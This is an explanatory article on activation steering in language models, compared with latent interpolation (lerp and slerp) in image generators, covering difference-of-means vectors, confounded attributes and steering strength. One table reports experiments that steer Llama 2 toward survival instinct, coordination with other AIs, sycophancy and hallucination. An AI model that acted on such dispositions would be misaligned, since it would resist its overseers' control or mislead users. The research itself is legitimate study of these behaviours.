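# What latent interpolation research in generative models teaches about steering language models

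## Latent spaces, transformer activations and the argument that links them

A generative model is a neural network that produces new examples resembling its training data, such as photographs of faces. Many image generators turn a list of numbers, called a latent vector, into a picture. The set of all such vectors is the model's latent space. Nearby vectors usually give similar pictures, so moving from one vector to another in small steps can change the first picture smoothly into the second. Researchers call this interpolation. *Sampling Generative Networks* (White, 2016) gives two reasons to do it: it helps to show that a model has not just memorised its training images, and it makes smooth transitions for creative work.

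Language models also compute long vectors, called activations, to predict the next word of a text. Activation steering changes these vectors while the model runs in order to change what it writes, usually by moving them in a straight line. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023) cites work on image generators as a forerunner of its method, including the vector White used to add a smile to a face.

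White also found that straight lines through a latent space can cross regions where the generator works badly, and proposed a curved path instead. Several recent papers on steering argue that language models have a similar problem. Whether White's reasoning applies to them depends on how similar transformer activations are to latent vectors, and on which steps of the argument depend on features that only image generators have.

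### How a latent vector becomes an image

A variational autoencoder (VAE) consists of two networks. The encoder compresses an image into a latent vector and the decoder rebuilds the image from it. Accurate rebuilding alone does not make a generator: as the monograph *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) explains, a random vector fed to the decoder of a plain autoencoder usually gives a meaningless picture. The VAE therefore adds a prior, a fixed probability distribution over latent vectors. It is typically the standard Gaussian N(0, I), in which every coordinate is an independent draw with mean 0 and variance 1. For each image x the encoder outputs a small cloud of latent vectors, q(z|x), and training maximises

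E[log p(x|z)] − KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z)).

The first term rewards faithful reconstruction. The second penalises the cloud's distance from the prior p(z). To make a new image, one draws z from the prior and decodes it. The clouds do not fit the prior perfectly, though, and White warns of "dead zones", places that are likely under the prior but lie off the surface the model learned in training.

A generative adversarial network (GAN) has no encoder in its original form. *Generative Adversarial Networks* (2014), which introduced the design, puts a prior on input noise and trains a generator to map that noise to data. A second network, the discriminator, learns to estimate whether an image is real or generated, and the generator learns to make images that the discriminator rates as more likely to be real. A VAE's decoder trains on latent vectors sampled from the encoder's output distribution, but a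 GAN's generator trains only on vectors drawn from the prior. Training therefore does not constrain the generator's output for vectors that the prior almost never yields.

A diffusion model begins at the other end. A fixed procedure adds noise to a training image in many small steps,

xᵢ = √(1 − βᵢ²) · xᵢ₋₁ + βᵢ · ε,

where ε is fresh Gaussian noise and βᵢ sets the amount. After enough steps only noise remains, and its distribution is N(0, I). A network then learns to undo the steps one at a time. Generation starts with a draw of pure noise and applies the network repeatedly, so the prior is the state in which the noising ends and the generation begins. The latent vector has as many entries as the image. In the original version each denoising step also involves a random draw, and one starting vector can lead to several images. Interpolation makes sense only with a deterministic sampler, for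 which the starting noise fixes the picture.

### What a transformer computes

A transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models, splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token position gets a starting vector, and a stack of layers then updates it. An attention block brings in information from earlier positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) processes each position separately. Both add their output to the running vector, which is the residual stream:

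h ← h + Attention(Norm(h)), then h ← h + MLP(Norm(h)).

Many of these experiments use Llama 8B, an open model from Meta, in which h has 4,096 entries. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every possible next token. It then picks a token, appends it to the text, and repeats the process.

Norm is the normalisation before each block. In the Llama models it divides h by the root mean square of its entries and multiplies each coordinate by a learned constant. Older models such as GPT-2 also subtract the mean. Doubling h leaves Norm(h) unchanged, so a block's input depends almost entirely on the direction of the activation rather than its length. Normalisation doesn't change the length of the residual stream, because it applies only to the copy that enters the block.

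Because of this normalisation, adding a concept to h also weakens everything else in it. Suppose someone adds a vector of equal length at right angles to h. The sum is √2 times as long as h, so after normalisation the original content of h reaches the next block at about 71% of its former strength. The basic VAE and GAN don't normalise the latent vector before the first layer.

### Steering and the straight line

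The standard steering operation is

h → h + αv,

with v the steering vector and α a number that sets the strength and sign of the push. The weights of the model stay as they are. Turner and colleagues obtain v from a single pair of prompts: they run the model on "Love" and on "Hate", record the activations at one layer, subtract, scale the difference, and add it at the same layer while the model processes a new prompt. More often v is a difference of means, the average activation over examples with a concept minus the average over examples without it. *Unsupervised Concept Vector Extraction for Bias Control in LLMs* (2025) calls this the most widely used method. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AXBENCH*, a benchmark of steering methods, compute it from 144 examples per concept, half of them with the concept.

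*From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) uses a typical set-up. The vector is the average activation on test items labelled "derail" minus the average on the other items, computed from 50 of the 100 items in the set. The experimenters add it at layer 40, so that about half the layers come after the edit, and at every token position during generation. They always pick the most probable next token, so that any difference in the output is due to α alone.

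White's smile vector has the same recipe: the mean latent vector of smiling faces minus the mean of faces that do not smile. The link with interpolation takes one line of algebra. Linear interpolation, or lerp, between vectors a and b is

lerp(a, b; t) = (1 − t)a + tb = a + t(b − a), with t running from 0 to 1.

Let a be μ₋, the mean of the activations without the concept, and b be μ₊, the mean of those with it. Then b − a is the difference-of-means steering vector, and moving from μ₋ towards μ₊ is the same as adding t times that vector to μ₋. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, treat "linear steering" and difference-of-means steering as the same method.

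In practice, however, nobody steers a centroid. The vector goes onto whatever activation h the current text has produced, and then

h + t(μ₊ − μ₋) = lerp(μ₋, μ₊; t) + (h − μ₋).

The result is the point on the line between the centroids plus the offset of h from the starting centroid. At t = 1 it is μ₊ + (h − μ₋), the target centroid plus that same offset. This is an ordinary activation if the activations with the concept form a shifted copy of those without it, but it may not be if the two groups spread out in different directions. If h already expresses the concept, the same addition overshoots.

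The number α also rarely equals t. Wu and colleagues scale v to length 1, so a full step between centroids would need α = ‖μ₊ − μ₋‖. They instead set α to the largest projection onto v in a set of evaluation texts, multiplied by a factor they tune. *Steering Awareness* (2025) keeps the raw length of the difference so that α = 1 means one full difference. *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* (Luo, Feng and colleagues, 2026) expresses α as a multiple of the average activation length and observes that the steering vector often has to be at least as long as the activation. Values of α from different papers are therefore not comparable, including those at which a model starts to produce nonsense.

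White takes two latent vectors of DCGAN, an early convolutional GAN, and decodes a series of points along the straight line between them. White then decodes a second series along an arc between the same endpoints (spherical interpolation, or slerp), and a viewer compares the two rows of pictures.

For language, Wurgaft and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B 49 prompts such as "What day is four days after Monday?", combining seven starting days with seven increments. They average the layer-28 activations of all prompts with the same correct answer to get one centroid per weekday. They then lay 50 points along a path between two centroids, such as Tuesday's and Friday's. At each point, they intervene on the last token's activation in 16 prompts and record the probability of each weekday and the combined probability of all other tokens. They check whether the model's answer passes through Wednesday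 and Thursday on the way. On the straight path, they overwrite the whole activation with the point on the line, which discards the offset h − μ₋. This is lerp in the strict sense, unlike the additive steering most practitioners use.

### The argument for transfer

The case for bringing curved paths from image generators to language models has four premises:

1. The later layers of the network work well only on a limited region of vectors.
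2. A straight path leaves that region.
3. Leaving the region damages the output.
4. Another path reaches the intended effect without the damage.

Steering papers usually phrase this in terms of a manifold, a curved, lower-dimensional surface on or near which natural activations lie, and call a vector far from it off-manifold. *Why Steering Works* (2026) assumes the first three premises in its model: activations concentrate near a manifold of unspecified shape, steering moves them along a roughly fixed direction, and a "validity" factor between 0 and 1 falls as they move farther. This does not require measuring distance from the manifold. If the resulting curve fits the data well, it confirms that capability declines as the push gets larger, but several other mechanisms could also cause that decline.

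*A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026) comes closer to a measurement. Beyond a certain steering strength, perplexity (a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text) and repetition rise sharply, and the paper takes this as a sign that generation has left the manifold. But because it infers the departure from the degraded output, the same numbers cannot show that leaving the manifold caused the degradation. Testing that requires an estimate of the natural region that does not depend on output quality, and Luo and colleagues supply one by training a separate model on activations alone.

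All four premises can be true of image latents and false of activations. One example is the premise that a network works well only in a limited region of its space. For a GAN, this follows from training, because the generator only received draws from the prior. The later layers of a transformer were trained on the outputs of earlier layers across an enormous range of texts, and normalisation removes differences in vector length before each block. These layers may well work on many vectors that no text would produce.

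Whether a straight line leaves the region depends on the region's shape. Samples from a high-dimensional Gaussian lie close to a sphere, so a straight line between two of them passes through the sphere's interior. A flat region contains every straight line between its points. According to the linear representation hypothesis, networks encode concepts as directions, and Wurgaft and colleagues say this hypothesis motivates linear steering. For concepts where the hypothesis is correct, there is no obvious reason why a moderate step in a straight line would cause problems.

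In a transformer, damage is also less closely tied to departure from natural activations. Half the network's layers may come after the edit, and they could correct a disturbance or ignore it. Damage can also occur without any departure, because a steering vector that mixes the intended concept with another can move the model to a natural but wrong state. Luo and colleagues steer with directions from a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits activations into many candidate concepts. When this steering fails, the direction may lead away from natural activations, or its label may just be inaccurate.

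Image researchers can get a formula for a better path from the Gaussian prior. For activations, researchers first have to find the shape the activations form, by fitting a surface or learning a density, and then use it to compute a geodesic (a locally shortest path under a chosen measure of length). Wurgaft and colleagues do this for weekdays, months, letters and ages, whose order is already known, and for grids and cylinders that they define themselves. They leave to future work refusal, sycophancy and persuasion, which are closer to what people want to steer.

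### Four structural differences

Transformers lack the known prior that image generators come with, but one can be estimated. Luo and colleagues trained diffusion models on one billion residual stream activations from web text, mostly at the middle layer. They used the Fréchet distance to compare generated and real activations. It is lower when two samples have more similar means and covariances. For Llama 1B, their best model reached 0.53, compared with 0.22 between two sets of real activations. For Llama 8B, the figures were 5.93 and 2.60. The generated activations were close to real ones, but a gap remained. An estimated density also differs from a VAE's prior, which is part of the training objective and shapes what the decoder can handle. The density is fitted after training and only describes the activations, so a low value at some point does not establish that the later layers would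 process that point badly.

Interpolation follows a path between two latent vectors, while steering shifts a single activation. The generator handles both ends of an interpolation well, or they are at least ordinary draws from the prior, so any problems arise between them and lessen as the path nears the second end. Steering starts from an activation the model handles well but isn't guaranteed to end at one, and we can infer less from the starting point the further the activation moves. Slerp is defined only between two endpoints, so using it for steering requires first choosing a target activation, which the formula h + αv doesn't need.

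A generator decodes a latent vector once. A diffusion model runs its network many times for one picture, but the user sets the starting noise only once. Steering usually repeats the intervention at every token, for up to 128 generated tokens in the benchmark of Wu and colleagues. Its effects can build up because attention at later positions draws on the altered activations of earlier ones, and because each token the steered model generates becomes part of the text it continues. The effect of a fixed vector also varies with the state to which it is added, as *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (2026) points out. A displacement that is harmless at one position could therefore still spoil a paragraph. Some experiments don't intervene at every token. *Steering Awareness* adds its vector only at the final token of the prompt, Turner and colleagues add theirs at a subset of positions, and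 Wurgaft and colleagues change one activation and read off one next-token distribution. This makes the weekday experiment the most similar to image interpolation, but also rather different from the way people use steering.

The remaining difference is that an interpolation shows every point along the path, so one bad frame ruins the sequence, whereas a steered model normally runs at a single value of α and never uses the points that a smaller α would give. If a straight and a curved path end at the same vector, a model steered to that vector behaves identically in both cases. A curved path can therefore help only if steering stops partway along it or if it leads to a different endpoint. Luo and colleagues reach a different endpoint without following a curve. They take the ordinary straight step, mix the resulting activation with noise, and denoise it with their diffusion model, which moves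 the vector towards the activations that real text produces.

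## Concept vectors made from averages

Steering starts with choosing a direction, usually the difference between two averages. Image researchers used this method years before anyone steered a language model with it, and they soon noticed that the difference contains more than the concept it is named after.

### From attribute vectors to steering vectors

Larsen, Sønderby and colleagues (2015), in *Autoencoding beyond pixels using a learned similarity metric*, trained a hybrid of a VAE and a GAN on CelebA, which has 202,599 photographs of faces with 40 yes-or-no labels such as "eyeglasses" and "bangs". The model didn't see the labels during training. Afterwards, they encoded every image and, for each label, subtracted the mean encoding of the images without it from the mean encoding of the images with it. They called the result a visual attribute vector. Adding the bangs vector to a face's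 encoding produced bangs that matched the face's hair colour and texture.

Larsen and colleagues credit the idea to word2vec, a 2013 system that gives each word a vector, so that "king" minus "man" plus "woman" is close to "queen". White took the method from Larsen and colleagues, and Turner and colleagues cite word2vec and both papers.

Other early steering papers have looser ties to this work. *Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023) mentions several papers on editing the latent spaces of image generators, but not Larsen's or White's. *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models* (Subramani, Suresh and Peters, 2022) builds on autoencoders for text. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2023) compares its method only with other work on language models. Still, the methods in the last two papers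 both subtract averages, so the problems that image researchers found with averages are relevant to them too.

### The smile vector and the blur vector

Larsen and colleagues warned that their method would have trouble with attributes that usually occur together, such as heavy make-up and lipstick. In their pictures, making a face male also tended to give it a moustache. *Deep Feature Consistent Variational Autoencoder* (2016) measured the correlations between 13 CelebA attribute vectors. The vector for "attractive" correlated strongly with the one for make-up and negatively with those for "male" and grey hair. The smile vector seemed to be one of the most independent, with almost no correlation with most of the others.

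White set up an online service that added smiles to pictures of faces or removed them, but noticed that removing a smile also made the face look more male. This happened because women in the CelebA data smile more often than men. White puts the rates at 58% and 42%, but these are the shares of female and male faces in White's table. According to the table's cells, about 53% of women and 40% of men are smiling, which is a smaller gap.

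White removed the gender effect from the pictures by copying images until both sexes were equally common among smiling and unsmiling faces, then recomputing the averages. The same method worked for a correlation that sampling didn't cause. People who smile in photographs usually have their mouths open, and balancing the two labels gave White separate vectors for smiling and for opening the mouth.

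White could not fix a second case this way. VAEs tend to produce blurry images, so White computed a vector from CelebA's "blurry" label and subtracted it from every latent vector before decoding. This is very close to steering, because every input gets the same push. The pictures became sharper but also brighter. White concluded that the people who labelled the data had been more likely to call dark images blurry. CelebA has no brightness label, so White could not balance the data for brightness. Instead, White blurred a large set of training images with a software filter, encoded both versions, and took the difference between their averages. The two sets differed only in blur, and the new vector sharpened the pictures without brightening them. White judged all these results by eye.

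Balancing later became a routine precaution. *Image Counterfactual Sensitivity Analysis for Detecting Unintended Bias* (2019) made smiling equally common in the positive and negative examples of every other attribute before computing its vectors, and also balanced the "male" label.

### How a correlated attribute gets into the average

A small model shows the mechanism. Suppose that smiling shifts a face's latent vector by u, being male shifts it by w, and everything else is equally common in both groups. The difference of means is then

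v = u + (share of men among smiling faces − share of men among unsmiling faces) · w.

In White's table, smiling men make up 17% of all images and smiling women 31%, so men are 17/48 = 35% of the smiling faces. For unsmiling faces the figures are 25% and 27%, which makes men 25/52 = 48%. Therefore

v = u − 0.13w.

Subtracting the smile vector v to remove a smile also adds 0.13w, a small step towards "male". The visible effect depends on the length of w. If changing gender moves the latent vector three times as far as adding a smile, the unwanted change is almost 40% as long as the intended one. The imbalance is much larger for open mouths, which appear in 75% of smiling faces and 23% of the others, so the uncorrected smile vector contains about half of the change needed to open a mouth.

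Rebalancing means copying smiling men until they count for 31 instead of 17, and unsmiling men until they count for 27 instead of 25. Men are then half of each group, so the bracket is zero and v = u. This works only for labelled attributes. It also assumes that a smile shifts men's and women's faces by the same vector. If it doesn't, the result is an average of two different vectors.

Chance has the same effect as bias when samples are small. The benchmark of Wu and colleagues has 72 texts in each group, so a feature that is unrelated to the concept and occurs in half of all texts will typically differ in frequency by about 8 percentage points between the groups. With a single pair of prompts, as in the method of Turner and colleagues, every difference between the two prompts goes into the vector at full strength. Panickssery and colleagues give this as a reason for using hundreds of pairs.

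### What steering vectors carry besides the concept

Panickssery and colleagues use the language-model counterpart of White's blurred copies. They start with multiple-choice questions that each have two answers, one of which shows a behaviour such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). For each question, they append the letter of that answer to one copy and the other letter to a second copy, then record the activations at the letter. They average the differences between the two copies over all questions. Topic, length and style are the same within each pair, so they cancel out.

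The difference between the letters A and B doesn't cancel within a pair. Panickssery and colleagues found that activations always separate by letter, but separate by behaviour only from about a third of the way through the layers. By the formula above, the letter difference cancels in the average if A marks the behaviour in exactly half of the questions. If A always marks it, the vector contains the full difference.

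*What Does Activation Steering Control?* (Gao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested vectors built from questions in which each answer letter always had the same meaning. It used NormBank, a dataset that classifies behaviour in a given situation as taboo, normal or expected, with A always standing for taboo, B for normal and C for expected. The researchers then kept each vector fixed and reassigned the letters in the test questions. For example, suppose a vector is meant to move answers from "taboo" to "expected", but A now stands for "expected" and B for "taboo". A vector that controls meaning should favour A over B, while one that controls letters should still favour C over A.

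Under all five reassignments, steering favoured the original letters over the intended meaning. With the letters unchanged, steering raised the log-probability of the target answer relative to the other one by 4.63, which multiplies the ratio of their probabilities by about a hundred. In the reassignment just described, the preference for the old letters still rose by 3.00, but the preference for the intended meaning fell by 0.33, and in another reassignment it fell by 0.97. A part of the vector with 15.4% of its squared length accounted for 96.3% of the letter effect.

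Letters didn't have the stronger effect in every test, so this result doesn't show that steering vectors generally encode answer letters. On MNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, letters had a stronger effect than meaning on average, but meaning had the stronger effect in one of the four models. Meaning also had the stronger effect on Social Chemistry 101, which rates everyday actions as good or bad. The Social Chemistry experiment steered at middle layers instead of three-quarters of the way through the network, where the letter effect is stronger, so either the layer or the dataset could explain the difference. Gao and colleagues changed the letters only when testing a vector, whereas the equivalent of White's replication would be to change them while building it.

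The data of Wu and colleagues have a similar problem. GPT-4o-mini writes all the texts that contain the concept, and the Gemma model they steer writes all the texts that don't, so the difference of means should also include any differences between the two models' prose. The texts without the concept are the same for all concepts, so much of this unwanted part is probably common to all the vectors, and subtracting the vectors' average might remove it.

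Some correlations come from the subject itself, not from accidents of sampling. *Steering Geometry* (Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues, 2026) computed vectors for 20 human values that a psychological theory arranges in a circle, with compatible values side by side and conflicting ones opposite each other. Similarities between the difference-of-means vectors followed the circle moderately well in a base model, with a rank correlation of 0.46, and less well after instruction tuning, at 0.24. Methods that optimise a vector for its effect on the output steered about as well, but their vectors showed almost no such pattern. With vectors that fit the circle better, steering towards one value also strengthened compatible values and weakened opposing ones. Abootorabi and colleagues consider this a merit, because people's values are connected in the same way. Someone who wants to change only one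 value would consider it an unwanted side effect, as White did the open mouths.

Steering can also fail or reverse when the letters are unchanged. In Llama 2 13B, adding the sycophancy vector of Panickssery and colleagues lowered the average probability of the sycophantic answer from 0.63 to 0.60, and subtracting it lowered the probability to 0.56. Adding the vector was meant to raise the probability, though the drop is small for a test of 50 questions. The vector did increase sycophancy in free-form answers.

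### Past the second endpoint

Interpolation ends at the second endpoint, but steering can go past it. Turner and colleagues multiply the difference between two prompts by a coefficient that is usually below 15 in absolute value, although a coefficient of 1 already covers the whole distance from one prompt to the other. With Wu and colleagues' scaling, a factor of 1 moves any activation that already points somewhat in the concept's direction further along it than any activation in their evaluation texts. *Inference-Time Intervention* (2023), which steers individual attention heads towards truthful answers, measures its steps in standard deviations of the natural activations along the chosen direction. This makes it easy to see how unusual the result is, at least along that direction.

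People take more than a full step because one full step often isn't enough to change the text. Subramani and colleagues used gradient descent to find, for each sentence, a vector that makes GPT-2 write that sentence. They averaged the vectors of 100 positive reviews and those of 100 negative reviews, then added multiples of the difference between the two averages to the vectors of new sentences. A full step adds the difference once. "The taste is excellent!" stayed the same after a full step towards the negative average. At 1.5 steps the model kept repeating "bitter taste", and at 2 steps it wrote "the taste is unpleasant." A negative review of some desserts also stayed the same after one step in the other direction and became positive at 1.5. Higher strengths often produced repeated words and phrases.

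Straight lines between two of their sentence vectors gave better results. The model wrote mostly grammatical text along the whole path, though sometimes only a fragment such as "four years ago". In this small test, points between two known vectors were safer than points beyond them, whereas image researchers worried mainly about the middle of the path.

Stronger steering generally reduces the quality of the text. Panickssery and colleagues restricted their range of strengths because larger ones made the text worse, according to both GPT-4 and human readers. Wu and colleagues tried 14 strengths per concept and had a language model score each answer from 0 to 2 on expressing the concept, following the instruction, and fluency. The instruction score fell steadily as strength increased for every steering method. The concept score rose and then fell when they steered at earlier layers, but rose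 more or less throughout at later ones. Later layers are closer to the output, so a vector there may simply make certain words more likely, even when the answer no longer makes sense.

Steering at moderate strengths can reduce fluency only slightly. When Turner and colleagues steered LLaMA-3 away from toxic text, toxicity fell from 0.114 to 0.108 and their measure of disfluency rose only from 6.3 to 6.7. With OPT, an older model, toxicity fell further, from 0.134 to 0.112, but disfluency rose from 8.9 to 13.8.

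Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, offer a formula for the range in which steering works. They asked Llama 3.1 8B whether it would say certain statements, such as ones typical of a psychopath. Before each question they put up to 128 example answers in character, and they added a difference-of-means vector at various strengths. If the model represents a concept as a direction, they argue, each unit of steering should add a constant amount to the log odds of the concept, log(p/(1 − p)), where p is its probability. The examples in the prompt add to the same sum:

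log odds = a·m + b + γN^(1−κ).

Here m is the steering strength, b sets the starting point, and N is the number of examples. The effect of the examples grows more slowly than N. When the formula was fitted to part of the data, it predicted the rest with a correlation of 0.98. It did about as well for Qwen 2.5 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 70B.

A straight line in log odds is an S-shaped curve in probability. Suppose the log odds of a behaviour start at −4 and rise by 2 with each unit of steering. The probability of the behaviour is then 2% without steering, 12% after one unit, 50% after two and 88% after three. The formula predicts this jump even if the representation is perfectly flat. When comparing steering with image generators, a sudden change in behaviour is therefore not enough to show that the activation has crossed a gap or left a curved surface.

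The formula holds only over a limited range of steering strengths. Bigelow and colleagues report the S-curve for strengths between −3 and 3 for the three "dark triad" personas (psychopathy, Machiavellianism and narcissism), and between −1.5 and 1.5 for two nihilistic ones. With much stronger steering, the probability drifts to 50%, or chance, even when the prompt contains many examples. This suggests that the model can no longer use the question or the examples, since merely exaggerating the persona would keep the probability near 100%. The drift doesn't show where in the network this happens.

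Bigelow and colleagues also fitted averages over many questions, which can hide questions where steering has a weak effect or pushes the answer in the wrong direction. Steering typically worked in only one or a few layers, and it had no clear effect in some models, such as phi-4-mini.

### Simple vectors compared with prompts

The obvious alternative to steering is to ask the model for the behaviour. Panickssery and colleagues tried both on Llama 2 13B, with these average probabilities for the answer that shows the behaviour:

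| Behaviour | Neither | Vector | Prompt | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination with other AIs | 0.22 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 0.54 |
| Corrigibility | 0.57 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| Hallucination | 0.54 | 0.78 | 0.52 | 0.87 |
| Myopic reward | 0.49 | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| Survival instinct | 0.35 | 0.63 | 0.52 | 0.78 |
| Sycophancy | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Refusal | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.92 |

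The vector alone beat the prompt alone for four of the seven behaviours, and the combination was best for five.

Wu and colleagues got a very different result with free-form answers. They combined the scores for concept, instruction-following and fluency into a harmonic mean, which is zero if any of the three is zero. Across 500 concepts and two Gemma 2 models, prompting scored 0.894 out of 2 and difference of means only 0.239, even though they chose the best strength separately for each concept. The two studies differ in models, concepts and prompts, but the type of test probably matters too. A vector can score well on a multiple-choice test by making the right letter more likely, and Gao and colleagues showed that some vectors do this without changing the model's judgement. A multiple-choice test also can't detect a loss of fluency.

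The benchmark also casts doubt on a check White proposed for attribute vectors. White used the dot product of a face's latent vector with an attribute vector to predict whether the face had the attribute. The predictions were right 86% of the time on average for a VAE, and White suggested comparing attribute vectors by this accuracy. In language models, detection accuracy is a poor guide to steering. Difference of means was among the best methods for detecting concepts in the tests of Wu and colleagues, ranking a text with the concept above one without it about 94% of the time. A linear probe, a simple classifier trained on activations, detected concepts equally well but scored just 0.098 at steering. Correlated features may be part of the reason. For example, lipstick helps to detect make-up, but a vector meant to add only make-up has to exclude lipstick.

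Wu and colleagues also trained a vector for both tasks at once, using a method called ReFT-r1. It steers exactly as difference of means does but scored higher, at 0.543. So changing the direction while still moving in a straight line closed almost half of the gap to prompting.

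## Straight and spherical paths through Gaussian latent spaces

Even with a well-chosen direction, moving a vector in a straight line changes its length. White blamed this for the weak pictures in the middle of straight interpolations. In a latent space with many dimensions, unlike one with two or three, nearly all Gaussian vectors have about the same length, and White's argument depends on this.

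### How long Gaussian vectors are

Let z be a draw from the standard Gaussian prior in d dimensions. Its squared length is

‖z‖² = z₁² + z₂² + … + z_d².

Each term has mean 1 and variance 2. The terms are independent, so their sum has mean d and standard deviation √(2d). Taking the square root divides small deviations around d by 2√d, so the length has a standard deviation of about

√(2d) / (2√d) = 1/√2 ≈ 0.71.

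A Gaussian vector therefore has a length of about √d, with a standard deviation of about 0.71 however large d is. Leśniak, Sieradzki and Podolak (2018), in *On Latent Distributions Without Finite Mean in Generative Models*, derive a similar result for other priors with independent entries. They compare the samples to a soap bubble because nearly all of them lie in a thin shell, with almost none inside it.

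The midpoint of two independent draws lies well inside that shell. Each entry of (a + b)/2 has variance ¼ + ¼ = ½, so the midpoint's length is about √(d/2), or 71% of √d. The shortfall is about 0.41√d standard deviations of a draw's length, so it grows with the size of the latent space. In White's example, d is 100 and the length falls from 10 to 7.1, about 4 standard deviations. Stable Diffusion, an open image generator, starts from noise with 16,384 entries in the version studied in *Norm-guided latent space exploration for text-to-image generation* (Samuel, Ben-Ari and colleagues, 2023), so the length falls from 128 to 90.5, about 53 standard deviations.

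The midpoint loses this much length because independent draws in many dimensions are nearly at right angles. For two vectors of length R at an angle θ, the midpoint has length R·cos(θ/2). It is 29% shorter than the endpoints at 90° but only 3% shorter at 30°, so linear interpolation between vectors at a small angle nearly preserves length.

### Slerp and White's pictures

Slerp follows the arc between the two vectors instead:

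slerp(a, b; t) = [sin((1 − t)θ) / sin θ] · a + [sin(tθ) / sin θ] · b.

White took the slerp formula from a 1985 paper by Ken Shoemake on animating rotations. For two latent vectors of length 10 at right angles, (10, 0) and (0, 10) with the remaining zero entries omitted, the lerp midpoint is (5, 5), which has length 7.1. Slerp weights both vectors by sin 45° / sin 90° = 0.71, so its midpoint is (7.1, 7.1), which has length 10.

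*Semantic Interpolation in Implicit Models* (Kilcher, Lucchi and Hofmann, 2017) shows that the slerp midpoint is the lerp midpoint divided by cos(θ/2), where θ is the angle between the endpoints. The two midpoints have the same direction, so any difference between the images generated from them is due only to length.

In White's comparison, the middle pictures of the straight rows are visibly worse than those of the arc rows, but the evidence is a few printed examples, without scores or a count of failures. The DCGAN that produced them also used a uniform prior, with entries drawn evenly from −1 to 1, rather than a Gaussian one. The argument still applies to this prior. By the general formula of Leśniak and colleagues, vectors of 100 uniform entries have a length of about 5.8 with a standard deviation of 0.26, so a midpoint length of 4.1 is more than 6 standard deviations too short.

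To test the effect of length, Samuel and colleagues varied the length of a starting vector while keeping its direction fixed, and generated an image with Stable Diffusion each time. The images looked best near length 128 and got worse as the vector got shorter or longer. FID and the rate at which a classifier recognised the intended object both showed the same pattern. FID is the Fréchet distance between real and generated images, computed on features from an image classifier (lower is better).

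Some generators are less sensitive. *Latent Diffusion Model without Variational Autoencoder* (2025) interpolates the starting noise of its own model in a straight line and still gets natural images, while images from comparable VAE-based models degrade.

### The most probable point is unlike any sample

The standard Gaussian has the log-density

log p(z) = −(d/2)·log 2π − ‖z‖²/2,

which is highest at the origin, where ‖z‖ = 0. Bodin, Stere and colleagues (2024), in *Linear Combinations of Latents in Generative Models*, give its value there for two versions of Stable Diffusion. The other columns follow from the formula, with ‖z‖² equal to d/2 at the midpoint of a straight path and to d for a typical sample.

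| Model | Entries | Origin | Straight midpoint | Typical sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 36,864 | −33,875 | −43,092 | −52,308 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 147,456 | −135,503 | −172,367 | −209,231 |

In the smaller model, the density at the origin is about e^18,432 times that at a typical sample, but in practice no sample lands near the origin. Density is probability per unit of volume, and in high dimensions there is hardly any volume near the origin. The volume of a thin shell at distance r grows as r^(d−1), so the probability density of a sample's length r is proportional to r^(d−1)·e^(−r²/2), which peaks close to √d.

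Coin tosses work the same way. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most probable sequence of 1,000 tosses is all heads. Nobody will ever see it, because there are vastly more sequences with about 600 heads.

A straight path therefore passes through points of higher density than its endpoints. Only the length of these points is unlikely, although White calls the points themselves extremely unlikely under the prior and Kilcher and colleagues describe low-density regions. Searching for the highest density would lead to the origin, and when Bodin and colleagues started Stable Diffusion 2.1 from there, it failed to produce a realistic image. Samuel and colleagues avoid this problem by scoring points only on their length, using gradient descent to find a path whose points all have probable lengths.

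### Why the right length is not enough

Bodin and colleagues also made a vector whose entries are all equal and scaled it to the most probable length. Both models failed on it, but an ordinary sample scaled to the same length gave a realistic picture. The networks had only received vectors that look like random noise, and length is just one property of such vectors.

This affects slerp in practice because people often want to interpolate between existing photographs. To find a starting vector for a photograph, they run the deterministic sampler backwards (inversion), and the resulting vector may not look like Gaussian noise.

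Bodin and colleagues inverted 200 photographs and applied the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to the resulting latent vectors, to check whether each vector's entries were distributed like Gaussian draws. Many of the vectors reproduced their photograph accurately but failed the test. Using slerp only on pairs in which both vectors passed avoided many poor pictures. However, the test ignores the order of the entries, so a Gaussian sample sorted from smallest to largest would also pass.

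*Toward individual-level calibration in affect recognition with perceptual adjustment queries* (2026) reports a similar problem with slerp between inverted faces. The pictures grew blurry towards the midpoint and sharpened again near the target, even after three attempts to fix this. The paper attributes the blur partly to inversion, which may not capture a face fully.

Slerp also doesn't extend naturally to more than two vectors, because its formula uses a single angle. Applying it twice gives a kind of average of three vectors, but the result depends on the order in which they are combined.

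The formula also assumes a prior centred on the origin. When the endpoints are at right angles, the two midpoint weights add up to 1.41, so if the prior had a nonzero mean μ, slerp midpoints would have a mean of about 1.41μ. *Be Tangential to Manifold* (2025) points out that researchers often use slerp on partly noised images, whose distribution is not yet Gaussian, and proposes a geodesic instead.

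### Restoring the latent distribution

Agustsson, Timofte and colleagues (2017), in *Optimal transport maps for distribution preserving operations on latent spaces*, correct the result of an operation so that it follows the prior again. Their method has three steps:

1. Choose the operation, such as averaging two latent vectors.
2. Work out how each entry of the result is distributed.
3. Replace each entry with the value at the same percentile of the prior.

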